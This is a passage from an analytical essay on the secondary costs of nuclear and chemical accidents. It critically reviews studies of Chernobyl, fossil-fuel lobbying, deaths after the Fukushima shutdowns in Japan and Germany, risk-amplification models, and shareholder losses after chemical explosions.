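The method improves on extrapolating a straight line, but it works only if the comparison countries resemble the United States in everything else that affected reactor construction after 1979. France, for instance, had a state-owned utility and little coal, so its reactor programme was less exposed to the problems that American utilities faced. If the comparison countries had better conditions for building reactors, the method will overstate the accident's effect. Three Mile Island may also have discouraged construction in those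 countries, which would lead the method to understate its effect.

An accident is sometimes easier to connect to a particular political decision than to a worldwide trend, but someone still has to check how much the decision changed. Nohrstedt, whose research Csereklyei reviews, concluded that Sweden would not have held its referendum on nuclear energy without Three Mile Island. The referendum led to a plan to phase out nuclear power by 2010. Yet the government then let operators load fuel into new reactors and build others, and it did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl despite immense public pressure. Italy, by contrast, closed all four of its plants after a referendum in 1987.

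The comparison should also subtract any benefits of the accidents. American reactors produced about 60% of their maximum output until 1985, but 90% by 2000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, that increase equals the output of another 50 reactors running at the old rate. Better training and maintenance after Three Mile Island might explain some of the improvement, though later research attributes part of it to the deregulation of electricity markets in the 1990s.

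### Chernobyl and the break of 1986

The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was much worse than the one at Three Mile Island. Explosions destroyed the reactor building on 26 April 1986, and radioactive material escaped for about nine days. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a preliminary draft, argues that Chernobyl caused the lasting slowdown in nuclear power's growth and that the fossil-fuel industry made the slowdown worse.

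The analysis covers the 34 countries in the dataset that have ever had a nuclear power plant. It measures how many operating reactors each country added per year, minus closures, and uses a regression to estimate how much this number changed after Chernobyl. The regression allows for permanent differences between countries, and some versions also adjust for income per person or let each country follow its own long-run trend.

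| Change in reactors added per country per year | No further adjustment | Adjusted for income | Adjusted for country trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 countries | −0.30 | −0.68 | −0.61 |
| 15 democracies | −0.70 | −1.19 | −1.01 |
| 19 other countries | +0.01 | −0.28 | −0.30 |

The decline was much larger in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. This is consistent with Fuhrmann's finding and with the idea that public fear matters more when voters can punish a government.

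Makarin and colleagues report that growth dropped immediately after Chernobyl, but this timing is weaker evidence of the accident's effect than it looks, because reactors take many years to plan and build. Most of those due to open in 1987 were already under construction when the accident happened. Governments could respond by delaying or cancelling them, but refusing to approve new reactors would reduce openings only years later. Construction starts had been falling since 1977, so openings were likely to decline in the second half of the 1980s even without Chernobyl.

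This is especially true of the United States, where the number of operating reactors rose steeply until Chernobyl and then stopped growing. In 1984, the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the U.S. Congress, had already written in *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* that "the present nuclear era is drawing to a close". The agency expected no new orders for three to five years, and possibly very few for another five or more. Chernobyl may have prevented a recovery, but it cannot have caused a shortage of orders that began before it.

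Poberejsky and Gex attribute 200 unbuilt American reactors to Three Mile Island. According to Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*, Makarin and colleagues' results imply that the country would have built over 170 more if trends before Chernobyl had continued. The two estimates cover mostly the same reactors, so at least one must be much too high, and adding them together would count the damage twice.

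### Who gained from the fear?

In the more original part of their Chernobyl study, Makarin and colleagues examined whether the accident made coal and oil companies' political opposition to nuclear power more effective. These companies had opposed nuclear power for decades. In the 1960s, coal companies, miners' unions and railways joined a lobby group that challenged federal support for it, and in 1970 the head of an oil company gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that opposed reactors.

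They linked donations from fossil-fuel companies to the votes of members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they received more money. After Chernobyl, they were less likely to vote for it and more likely to vote against it when they received more. The change was concentrated in close votes, where between 40% and 60% of members voted yes. Donations also increased after the accident.

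This pattern suggests, but does not prove, that lobbyists' money had more influence once voters were afraid. Companies choose whom to support, and they may have given more to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Before Chernobyl, by contrast, larger donations were associated with more support for nuclear power on the most important bills. Makarin and colleagues think this is probably because companies had more reason to try to sway members who were likely to vote for it.

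Newspapers showed a similar change. Those with more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it than those with less, even though the fossil-fuel industry did not significantly increase its advertising. Editors may have wanted to please their advertisers, or their readers may already have been more worried about nuclear power.

In Britain, Makarin and colleagues studied speeches in Parliament because it held almost no votes on nuclear regulation. After Chernobyl, members officially sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear energy, even compared with other Labour members and with those sponsored by other unions. They were no more likely than others to raise unrelated questions of public safety, so general concern about safety probably doesn't explain the change. Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear energy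 as a way to depend less on coal miners, and the accident gave the miners' allies a strong argument against nuclear power.

Interest groups can therefore enlarge an accident's aftermath without inventing the public's fear. They already have money, contacts and a reason to want a rival industry to shrink, and the accident gives them an audience. In the social amplification framework, they are stations that profit from a stronger signal. The French cheese-makers who welcomed their Swiss competitors' listeria scandal had a similar interest, although the scare soon spread to their own cheese.

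For a regulator, this means S(N) depends on who competes with the industry and how much political influence those competitors have. The same accident could do little secondary damage in a country without a coal industry and a great deal in one where miners or oil companies can sway close votes. The number of deaths would be the same in both, so no value of α could capture the difference.

### The estimate of 318 million life years

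Makarin and colleagues estimate that the decline in nuclear construction after Chernobyl increased air pollution, leading to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, including 141 million in the United States and 33 million in Britain. If this is even roughly right, the secondary harm was far greater than the direct harm, and a regulator in 1985 should have been willing to spend enormous sums to prevent a disaster like Chernobyl.

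The calculation first estimates how many reactors countries did not build because of the accident. It then uses satellite measurements from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how nuclear plants affect local air pollution. Finally, it converts the extra pollution into lost years of life, using a relationship between the two from earlier research.

The result depends heavily on the first step. If the declines in the table applied to all 34 countries in every year from 1987 to 2020, the smallest estimate for all countries, 0.30, would mean about 350 missing reactors, and the largest, 0.68, would mean about 790. Makarin and colleagues count 441 reactors in operation today. Both figures depend on the assumption that countries would otherwise have kept adding reactors at about their earlier pace for more than three decades, regardless of changes in costs, electricity demand or the price of gas.

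The loss would shrink roughly in proportion if Chernobyl prevented fewer reactors than assumed. If 170 missing American reactors correspond to 141 million lost life years, and Chernobyl prevented only 50 of those reactors, the American loss is about 41 million life years. If the industry had already stopped ordering reactors for good by 1984, the American loss from Chernobyl is close to zero.

The estimate of 141 million life years is also much higher than the Three Mile Island study would suggest. Poberejsky and Gex imagine an American grid that gets 94% of its power from nuclear energy, with reactors about three times as powerful as the real ones, and estimate that it would have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths between 1979 and 2020. If we assume that each death from air pollution shortens a life by ten years, 141 million life years correspond to 14 million deaths, which is about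 six times as many for a less ambitious nuclear programme.

Makarin and colleagues warn against taking the 318 million figure literally. They present it as a sign that the consequences were important. They decline to say whether the world would have been better off overall with more reactors. More reactors would also have meant more chances of a meltdown, a risk the researchers could not reliably value.

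They did find that the slowdown may have made nuclear power itself more dangerous. When democracies stopped building new reactors, they kept old ones running past their planned retirement dates to meet demand. Incident reports show that these older plants are more likely to have accidents. Public opposition to new reactors, driven by fear of another Chernobyl, may therefore have increased the risk of nuclear accidents as well as pollution from coal.

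Slower growth of nuclear power plausibly led to more deaths, since fossil-fuel plants supplied much of the electricity that new reactors could have produced, and their smoke kills people. Researchers can estimate the effect much more firmly when a country closes working reactors, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, because they know which plants closed and do not have to guess how many the country would have built.

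### Nuclear power in the United States in 2026

No utility started building a new American reactor for about 30 years after Three Mile Island, and the projects that followed went badly. In 2017, two utilities in South Carolina abandoned a pair of unfinished reactors because of delays and rising costs. The expected cost of another pair in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and work continued only after the federal government promised financial support. Makarin and colleagues contrast this with China, where recent reactors took four to six years to build and cost about $2 billion each. High costs are a separate obstacle to new reactors, though regulations that date from the accident may be responsible for some of them.

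Power companies are also trying to get more electricity from the reactors they already have. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates to unlock clean…* describes a $4.3 billion deal to upgrade equipment and add 890 megawatts, about as much as a whole reactor might supply. Upgrades avoid the risks of building new reactors, but the capacity they can add to an existing fleet is limited.

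The most symbolic project is at Three Mile Island itself. Unit 1, which stands beside the reactor that melted down, closed in September 2019. Five years later its owner, Constellation Energy, announced that it would restart the reactor as the Crane Clean Energy Center. Microsoft agreed to buy the power for 20 years, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Crane Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*. The federal government has provided a $1 billion loan, according to Fox Business' *Energy secretary says grid must be built for ‘peak demand’*. The Three Mile Island name evidently did not deter Microsoft, which needed large amounts of electricity for data centres.

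The NRC and the Department of Energy found no significant environmental impact from the proposed restart at Three Mile Island, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (28 September 2026). Constellation aims to produce electricity there before the end of 2027, Acharya reported in June in *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval* (2026). Earlier projections had put the restart as late as 2031, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. The outlook improved when federal energy regulators let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of grid connection rights from another of its plants, in Philadelphia.

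## What did the shutdowns after Fukushima cost in lives and money?

After the Fukushima accident, Japan and Germany shut down existing reactors, so researchers can focus on what replaced the lost electricity and who suffered as a result.

The accident began on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami 13 to 15 metres high into the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The water disabled the power supply for the reactors' cooling systems, and several cores melted. Japan had 54 reactors, 37 in operation. The government first ordered shutdowns in areas with a high earthquake risk, then suspended the other reactors over the following months. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of the country's electricity, but by May 2012 it supplied none.

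### Four death tolls

The earthquake and tsunami killed far more people than anything that followed. Japan's National Police Agency has confirmed about 15,900 deaths and still lists about 2,500 people as missing. These people would have died even if Japan had never built a reactor, so they don't belong in any estimate of the harm from the nuclear accident.

The toll from radiation is much smaller and mostly hypothetical. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, report no deaths directly attributable to radiation exposure. They cite a projection by Ten Hoeve and Jacobson of about 130 long-run deaths, with a range of 15 to 1,100. The projection assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. In 2018, Japan's labour ministry accepted a compensation claim for one plant worker's death from lung cancer, though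 such a ruling does not establish what caused the disease.

The evacuation killed more people than radiation did. Many evacuees were old or ill, and the move interrupted their care. The newspaper Tokyo Shimbun asked municipalities in Fukushima how many deaths they linked to the nuclear evacuation, and counted 1,232 by March 2015 and 1,368 a year later. Fukushima Prefecture's official count of disaster-related deaths is higher, at more than 2,300, but it probably overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation because it also includes people who fled damage from the earthquake or tsunami. Local panels decide which deaths to include, and they often have to judge whether a frail person would have died anyway.

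The loss of nuclear electricity accounts for the remaining deaths. Nobody can identify the individual victims, because it slightly raised the death rate from ordinary causes such as heart disease. Neidell and colleagues estimate at least 1,280 extra deaths in Japan's largest cities from 2011 to 2014, and over 4,500 nationwide.

They conclude that higher electricity prices killed more people than the accident did. That conclusion depends on the national figure, because the 1,280 deaths in the cities are slightly fewer than the accident's 1,362, a total that combines projected radiation deaths with the evacuation deaths known in March 2015. The comparison also counts evacuation deaths as part of the accident. If we count them as secondary consequences instead, because they came from the response to the radiation rather than the radiation itself, nearly all the deaths that followed from the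 meltdown were secondary.

### From idle reactors to cold homes

According to the argument about prices, the shutdowns caused deaths by making electricity more expensive. Power companies replaced nuclear power by burning imported coal, gas and oil, some of it in old plants that had been idle. Fossil fuels' share of Japan's power generation rose from 62% to 88% in four years. These fuels cost more per unit of electricity, so household prices went up. Households then used less electricity, particularly in winter, and more people died in very cold weather.

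This last link is plausible in Japan because most homes there use air conditioners for heating as well as cooling. Cold thickens the blood and narrows blood vessels, which is especially dangerous for old people.

The effect of prices on behaviour is hard to measure because, in most markets, behaviour affects prices too. A cold winter raises demand, which can raise the price. Japan was an exception because each of its ten regions had a single electricity company whose rates were regulated. To raise them, the company needed the economy ministry's permission and had to justify the request by its costs. Rates therefore rose in sudden jumps, at different times in different regions, and the size of the increases depended largely on how much nuclear power the region had used and what replaced it.

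| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Rise in household price, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Neidell and colleagues collected monthly data on electricity prices, household electricity spending and deaths, along with hourly temperatures, in 21 cities from 2007 to 2014. They found that a 10% rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 5%. The response was clearest two months after the price rise, which makes sense because people learn the price from their bills.

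A second regression then tested whether cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive. Leaving out most of the terms, it is

ln(death rate) = α × H + δ × ln(price) + λ × H × ln(price) + other factors

where H is the number of hours below 0°C. If λ is positive, each freezing hour does more harm at a higher price. The other factors remove permanent seasonal differences between cities, changes that affected the whole country in a given month, and anything that made a whole year unusual in one city, such as a local recession or an energy-saving campaign.

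λ was positive. An hour below freezing raises a month's deaths by about 0.028%, and a 10% higher price adds about 0.010 percentage points to that, with an interval of roughly 0.003 to 0.018. The result survived when the researchers left out Hokkaido, which has by far the coldest winters, and when they adjusted for air pollution and wind chill.

The death toll can be roughly estimated from deaths in freezing weather. The 21 cities had 310,000 deaths a year, or about 26,000 a month, so each freezing hour caused about seven deaths. With 237 freezing hours a year, that makes about 1,700 deaths a year. Prices rose by an average of 5.8% a year, which added about 1.6 deaths per freezing hour, or about 370 a year. Neidell and colleagues did the calculation separately for each age group and got 320 deaths a year, or 1,280 over four years.

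They give no interval for the total. If it is as uncertain as λ, the 1,280 deaths could be anywhere from about 400 to 2,200, and the national figure from 1,400 to 7,700. The national range also holds only if the rest of Japan resembles the 21 big cities, which have just 28% of the population, in climate, heating and response to prices.

### How firm is the price estimate?

Hours between 0°C and 4°C raised mortality about as much as freezing hours did, but higher prices did not make them significantly more deadly. If people died because they heated their homes less, one would expect higher prices to have some effect at these temperatures too. The cities had about five times as many hours in this range as freezing ones, so even a small effect in either direction would change the total considerably.

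The spending data also leave out people who live alone, because the survey had too few of them in each city. That excludes many old people, whose response to a higher bill may matter most.

The shutdown caused only part of the rise in electricity prices. Okinawa had no reactors, but its price still rose by 14%, partly because oil was expensive. If Tokyo's price would also have risen by 14% without the shutdown, then the shutdown explains 24 percentage points of Tokyo's 38% rise. The comparison is crude because Okinawa also changed its mix of fuels.

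The calculation also lowers the total, however, by multiplying each year's deaths by the price change since the previous year, not since 2010. If prices rise by 5.8% every year, households in the fourth year face all four increases, so measuring against 2010 would make the total about two and a half times as large. This may be one reason to read 1,280 deaths as a minimum, as Neidell and colleagues do.

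*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019) estimates that higher electricity prices after the shutdowns caused 1,280 deaths, and concludes that ending nuclear production "caused more harm than good". A later text, which followed publication in the Journal of Health Economics in 2021, keeps the estimate but drops that verdict. It still says that more people died from the higher prices than from the accident, but it also mentions the evacuations, the cost of cleaning up and the problem of storing spent fuel. The change was sensible, because showing that the shutdowns did more harm than good would require comparing their harm with the accidents they might have prevented, which the study did not estimate.

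Japan's economy ministry estimated that replacement fuel cost an average of 3.1 trillion yen a year from 2011 to 2014, or 0.65% of GDP. That is roughly $30 billion to $40 billion a year at the exchange rates of the time.

### Saving electricity in the heat

Prices were only one reason people used less electricity. The government feared blackouts, so it set regional targets for cutting summer consumption and ran a large campaign to meet them. It asked households to set air conditioners no lower than 28°C, or to use fans instead. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) estimates that the campaign led to about 7,710 premature deaths a year.

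He and Tanaka used a method similar to the price study's, with the saving target in place of the price. In 2011, for example, the target was 15% in the Tokyo region, while Okinawa had none. They used monthly deaths by prefecture from 2008 to 2015 to test whether extreme temperatures killed more people where the target was higher. They left out the three prefectures that the tsunami hit hardest. They also counted effects over the following two months, in case the heat killed people who would have died within weeks anyway.

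People did what the government asked, and in the Tokyo and Tohoku areas the average air-conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer. Across the country, ambulance trips for heatstroke rose by 32% after the accident, although extremely hot days were no more common than before. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it fits the explanation that less air conditioning led to more heatstroke.

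The estimate of 7,710 is well under 1% of Japan's annual deaths, so it depends on how well the regression accounts for everything else that affects mortality. The target is also an indirect measure. Regions that had relied on nuclear power had higher targets, so any other change there after 2011 that made heat more dangerous could look like an effect of the campaign.

The two studies have different findings for summer and winter. Neidell and colleagues found no significant effect of electricity prices on deaths in hot weather, and cite government surveys showing that households cut their electricity use by 4.9% in winter and 2.7% in summer. He and Tanaka report that electricity use per person fell by 8.5% in summer and by less than 1% in winter. The surveys compare 2012 with the year before, while He and Tanaka compare averages over several years, which might explain part of the gap. People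 may also respond to bills by heating less and to public appeals by cooling less, since the appeals were about summer.

Adding the two death tolls would be wrong because they may overlap. He and Tanaka treat higher prices as part of the campaigns, and they let the target affect deaths throughout the year, in cold weather as well as in heat. About 60% of the deaths in their estimate occurred in summer, according to Eco-Business' *Energy saving policies could put lives at risk as global heating intensifies*. That leaves roughly 3,100 deaths a year in other seasons, some of which may also be counted in the price study.

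He and Tanaka attribute between 10% and 30% of the fall in electricity use to prices. If prices caused the same share of the deaths, they would account for about 770 to 2,300 of the 7,710. The national figure from the price study works out at about 1,100 a year, which is within that range. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the studies place the deaths in different seasons. An analyst who wants a single figure for Japan should use one study or the other. Both leave out deaths from the smoke of the extra fossil fuel.

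### Germany replaces reactors with coal

Germany had 17 reactors in 2011. It took eight of them offline within days of the Fukushima accident and never restarted them, and it closed two more by 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimate that closing those ten reactors cost society about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from deaths due to air pollution.

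The effect of the shutdowns on German coal use is the difference between how much coal the country burned and how much it would have burned if it had built the same wind and solar plants and kept its reactors. A simple look at the statistics would miss this effect, because coal plants produced about as much electricity in 2017 as in 2010, while wind and solar power grew rapidly.

To answer it, Jarvis and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much a given power plant would produce under given conditions. They used about 4.5 million hourly observations of plants from 2015 to 2017, along with data on electricity demand, weather, fuel prices and the characteristics of each plant. They treated each connection to a neighbouring country as another plant so the model could also predict imports.

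They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017, once under actual conditions and once as if the ten closed reactors were still running at 80% of capacity on average. The second run left less demand for other plants to meet. The difference between the runs is the estimated effect of the closures. Most of the replacement electricity came from coal plants and imports.

The model had to treat each power plant separately because a tonne of soot does more harm near a city than in open country. Its predictions for single hours were only moderately accurate, explaining 61% of the variation in data not used to fit it. For yearly averages, which matter more here, it explained 93%. However, the method does not produce conventional standard errors, and the test cannot show whether the model would be accurate for Germany with ten more reactors running, because no data exist for that case.

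Seventy per cent of $12 billion is $8.4 billion, which represents about 1,050 deaths a year at an illustrative value of $8 million per death. The total would change a great deal with a different value for a death or a different estimate of how harmful soot is.

*The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (2022), the published version of the study, puts the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The working paper's preliminary estimate of $12 billion, which some people still quote, was worth about €10.6 billion at the average 2017 exchange rate, above the published range. In both versions, most of the cost comes from air pollution deaths.

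The main estimate assumes that Germany builds the same amount of renewable power whether or not it closes the reactors. But the government raised its renewable targets when it decided on the phase-out, so Jarvis and colleagues also consider a case in which Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable electricity by 2017 if it had kept the reactors. The ten closed reactors would have produced about 77 terawatt-hours a year at 80% of capacity. On those figures, new wind and solar plants that the phase-out encouraged could have replaced almost two-fifths of the lost output by 2017. This would be a secondary benefit, and S(N) should include it.

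### Accident, policy or earlier plan?

Protests against nuclear plants in Germany began in the 1970s, and Chernobyl's fallout strengthened the opposition. Gerhard Schröder's government, which took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated a plan to close all the existing ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's government then extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. After Fukushima, as an estimated 250,000 people protested, her government returned to a version of the old plan.

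The $12 billion therefore measures the cost of closing ten reactors compared with keeping all ten open, which is the right comparison for judging the phase-out. The figure is probably too high as an estimate of what the Fukushima accident cost Germany, because some of the ten might have closed under the earlier policy anyway. A fairer estimate would count only the years of operation that each reactor lost because the government changed its mind in 2011. It would also require a guess about whether a later government would have kept Merkel's extension, which was already controversial.

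The disaster did not damage Germany's reactors, but it wrecked some of Japan's. No policy could have brought those back, so part of Japan's lost electricity was a direct consequence of the disaster. Japan's other reactors stayed off because of decisions by governments and regulators. Estimates based on the whole shortage include both kinds of loss.

The heat deaths also depended on how the government chose to reduce demand for electricity during the shortage. It could have told households with elderly members to keep cooling their homes, and demanded larger cuts from offices and factories instead. If He and Tanaka are right, this might have saved thousands of lives a year even with every reactor off. A regulator would therefore find it hard to estimate S(N) in advance, because the secondary harm from a shutdown depends on how well the government manages it.

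### The case for switching off

These figures don't show that Japan was wrong to stop its reactors in 2011. A tsunami had just overwhelmed a plant that regulators considered safe, and other plants stood on the same earthquake-prone coasts. If regulators had misjudged one site, they might have misjudged others in the same way. This is a sound way to reason from an accident's signal value, and it supports at least a pause for inspection.

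Fukushima's low radiation toll is also a poor guide to the toll of the next accident, because much of the fallout blew out over the Pacific. Neidell and colleagues themselves warn that a meltdown can be catastrophic and that future radiation deaths may not be as low as those projected for Fukushima.

Japan created a new nuclear regulator in 2012, which issued stricter standards against earthquakes and tsunamis the following year. In 2024, after a review, the regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. The mortality studies leave out the benefit of a shutdown that leads to such a finding.

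The price study's national figure works out to about 95 deaths for each month of the shutdown, and He and Tanaka's to about 640. These are averages, and the true number would depend on the season. A government that took these figures seriously would inspect the most exposed plants first and let the others run, or restart them as soon as they passed inspection. Apart from two reactors at the Ohi plant, which ran from July 2012 to September 2013, Japan restarted no reactors until August 2015, more than four years after the accident.

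The safety argument is weaker for Germany. Jarvis and colleagues say that even the largest estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste are far below $12 billion a year. The published cost is lower. Suppose that a severe accident in Germany would cost €300 billion, an invented figure. To justify a cost of €3 billion a year, closing the ten reactors would have to prevent one such accident per century, or one per 1,000 years of operation of each reactor. At €8 billion a year, it would have to prevent one about every 38 years. If an accident could cost several times more, a correspondingly lower risk would justify the phase-out.

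In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents and notice air pollution less. Some supporters may care more about a rare catastrophe than about the same number of deaths spread over many years, in which case better information about risks would not change their minds. It is a separate question whether safety decisions should count the consequences of a mistaken reaction to an accident.

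### Japan restarts, Germany does not

Japan has been slowly restarting its reactors. By the end of 2024, power companies had restarted 14, about a quarter of the number it had before the accident. In early 2026 Tokyo Electric Power, which owns Fukushima Daiichi, restarted its first reactor since the disaster, at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant on the opposite coast. Neidell and colleagues found that even after restarts began, household electricity prices stayed at least 10% above their earlier level in every year after 2014 that they checked.

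Germany had planned to close its last reactors by the end of 2022, but the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine led the government to keep three of them running until April 2023. It has not reopened any since.

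## Do secondary consequences grow with the number of deaths?

Large secondary costs, such as those of the shutdowns after Fukushima, support giving large disasters extra weight only if the expected secondary cost per death, S(N)/N, rises with the number of deaths, N.

The word "expected" matters here because most accidents don't shut down an industry. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs $50 billion and follows a one-death accident with probability 0.1 and a 100-death accident with probability 0.2. The expected shutdown cost is then $5 billion for the small accident, S(1), and $10 billion for the large one, S(100). The large accident is worse than any single small one, but its expected cost per death is $100 million rather than $5 billion. If each small accident can trigger its own shutdown, a hundred of them have an expected shutdown cost of $500 billion.

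A government can't close the same industry a hundred times. If the first shutdown is permanent, the hundred small accidents can cost at most $50 billion. They will almost certainly cost that much, because the chance that none of them triggers the shutdown is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The small accidents are then five times as costly as the large one, instead of fifty times. On average, the shutdown would come at about the tenth accident and prevent the other ninety, so an analyst should count the 90 lives saved against its cost.

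If the response is a single permanent shutdown, the large accident in this example is the worse option only if fewer than about one in 450 one-death accidents would close the industry. The case for extra weight depends heavily on how rarely small accidents provoke a severe response, which is hard to find out because few people study accidents that provoked no response.

### Ratings of imaginary accidents

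Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff based their 1984 objection to the exponent model partly on two small rating studies. In one, 21 women rated ten hypothetical accidents on scales that included how much effort society should make to prevent each from happening again. A reactor accident with one death scored 7.0, and a flood with 2,700 deaths scored 3.5.

If ratings were sums of money, the women would have spent 5,400 times as much per death on the reactor. Even if only the order of the ratings matters, raising the number of deaths to a power above zero can't put one death ahead of 2,700. Signal value is one possible explanation. The women may also have thought that engineers can do more about reactors than about the weather, in which case the ratings partly measure how preventable each accident seemed.

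In the other study, 78 students rated 30 hazards, and ratings of signal value and seriousness had a correlation of 0.94, so either rating accounts for 88% of the variation in the other. The correlation is so high that students who gave both ratings may have treated "serious" and "a warning of worse to come" as nearly the same question. The study also compares different hazards, so it can't show whether a train crash with 50 deaths alarms people more than one with five.

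Both samples were small and unrepresentative of the public, and a person who rates an imaginary accident as very serious may do nothing after a real one.

### A hundred real events

A conference paper, *Social amplification of risk* (1989), then used a database of 128 past hazard events, mostly from the previous ten years. It concluded that amplification substantially shapes an event's social and economic impacts, in ways that depend systematically on the kind of risk. In 1992, Renn and colleagues found that the number of people exposed to a hazard affected public concern more than the number injured or killed.

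*Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993) gives the fullest account of the statistics. It uses 108 events that the New York Times covered between 1976 and 1987, ranging from plane crashes and chemical spills to reports on radon and the side effects of vaccines. Three scientists rated the physical consequences, including casualties (people injured or killed). A news database supplied the number of follow-up stories and how long they continued. Students at the University of Oregon read a short version of each story and rated how badly they thought managers were handling the risk, how much danger lay ahead, and what they would be willing to do about it. Twelve experts in risk, journalism, law and politics rated each event's political and economic impact from 0 to 10.

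Burns and colleagues then fitted a structural model, a set of linked regressions in which one variable can affect another directly or through a third. The equation for societal impact was

impact = 0.50 × public response + 0.32 × media coverage + 0.15 × property damage + 0.08 × casualties + error

with every variable in standard deviations. An event one standard deviation above average in coverage therefore tends to be 0.32 standard deviations above average in impact, if the other variables stay the same. The four variables explained 62% of the variation in impact.

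Casualties also increase coverage, by 0.28, so their total effect on impact is 0.08 + 0.28 × 0.32, or 0.17. Perceived mismanagement has no direct effect on impact in the model, but it makes the public more willing to act, both directly (0.42) and by making future accidents seem more likely. Its total effect is 0.23. Burns and colleagues concluded that the public's view of management predicts an event's impact better than the number of casualties does.

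That ranking is less secure than it sounds. They repeated the ratings with new students and new experts, and fitted the model by a second method, partial least squares, which makes fewer assumptions about the data. Multiplying the published coefficients along each path gives these total effects on societal impact:

| Method and sample | Casualties | Perceived mismanagement | People and area exposed | Media coverage |
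|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance model, first sample | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Covariance model, second sample | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Covariance model, both samples | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Partial least squares, first sample | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Partial least squares, second sample | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

Mismanagement matters more than casualties in two versions, equally in one and less in two. The safer conclusion is that both matter and neither accounts for most of the variation. A more robust result is that the number of casualties had no detectable direct effect on how the public said it would respond. The students were far more willing to act against a pesticide in flour and pancake mix than after a collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people.

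None of the five versions tests whether S(N)/N rises with N. The casualty scale is coarse: a leak that injured nobody scored 1, and an airliner crash with 137 deaths scored only 4. The impact scale stops at 10, so no event could score more than ten times as high as one that scored 1. An analysis like this can show that impact rises with the toll, but not that it rises faster than the toll does.

The outcome was also the experts' judgment rather than a measured loss, and people who remember an event as a big story may assume that it had a big impact. Burns and colleagues say they probably overestimated the direct effect of coverage. Laguna (2009) tried to address part of this problem in a study of chemical explosions, where journalists and investors respond to the same facts. She used other influences on coverage, such as the amount of competing news that day, to isolate its effect. Extensive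 coverage reduced the responsible firm's stock market losses at first and increased them only after some months.

### What shareholders lose

Share prices are a useful check because they measure losses in money. An *event study* estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, uses this to predict their return after an accident, and treats the difference between the actual and predicted return as the accident's effect. The measured loss combines direct consequences, such as damage to the plant and expected compensation to victims, with secondary ones, such as lost customers and stricter rules. It also leaves out losses to people who don't own shares.

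Capelle-Blancard and Laguna (2010), in *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?*, applied this method to 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries from 1990 to 2005. The firms lost an average of 1.3% of their market value, or $306 million, over two days. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164 million over three days, with a 95% interval of $86 million to $242 million. A release of toxic chemicals was associated with a loss of about $1 billion, though that estimate was much less precise.

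The figure of $164 million per casualty comes from a regression that fits a straight line. This assumes that the tenth casualty costs as much as the first, so the regression can't show whether each further death costs more. Some explosions that hurt nobody also cost the firm money, and a fixed cost of that kind makes the average loss per casualty fall as the toll rises.

Six months later, the number of casualties no longer had a significant effect, while a toxic release was associated with an additional loss of 12%, possibly because claims and clean-up costs from pollution take months to assess. Firms with more previous accidents also lost more, which suggests that investors, like the public in the signal value account, draw conclusions from a pattern of accidents.

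Brown, Corbet and colleagues, in *Do industrial incidents in the chemical sector create equity market contagion?*, tested more directly whether large tolls have different consequences. They sorted 60 American chemical accidents from 2000 to 2013 by the number of people injured or killed, and also followed about ten competitors of each firm involved.

| People injured or killed | Firm's shares after 30 days | Competitors' shares after 30 days |
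|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | −3.1% | +0.8% |
| 10–99 | −4.0% | −1.2% |
| 100 or more | −5.8% | −5.1% |

A tenfold rise in casualties increases the firm's own loss by less than half. Its competitors gain after small accidents and lose after larger ones. Brown and colleagues call the gain a switch effect, in which customers move to another supplier, and the loss contagion, in which investors expect new rules or a worse reputation for the whole industry.

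This kind of threshold could justify extra weight. For a firm worth $10 billion with ten competitors of the same size, these percentages imply that an accident with five casualties would leave the industry as a whole about $500 million better off. One with 30 casualties would cost the industry $1.6 billion, or $53 million per casualty, and one with 300 would cost $5.6 billion, or $19 million per casualty. The cost per casualty rises sharply as the accident crosses the threshold and then falls again, so no single exponent fits even this case.

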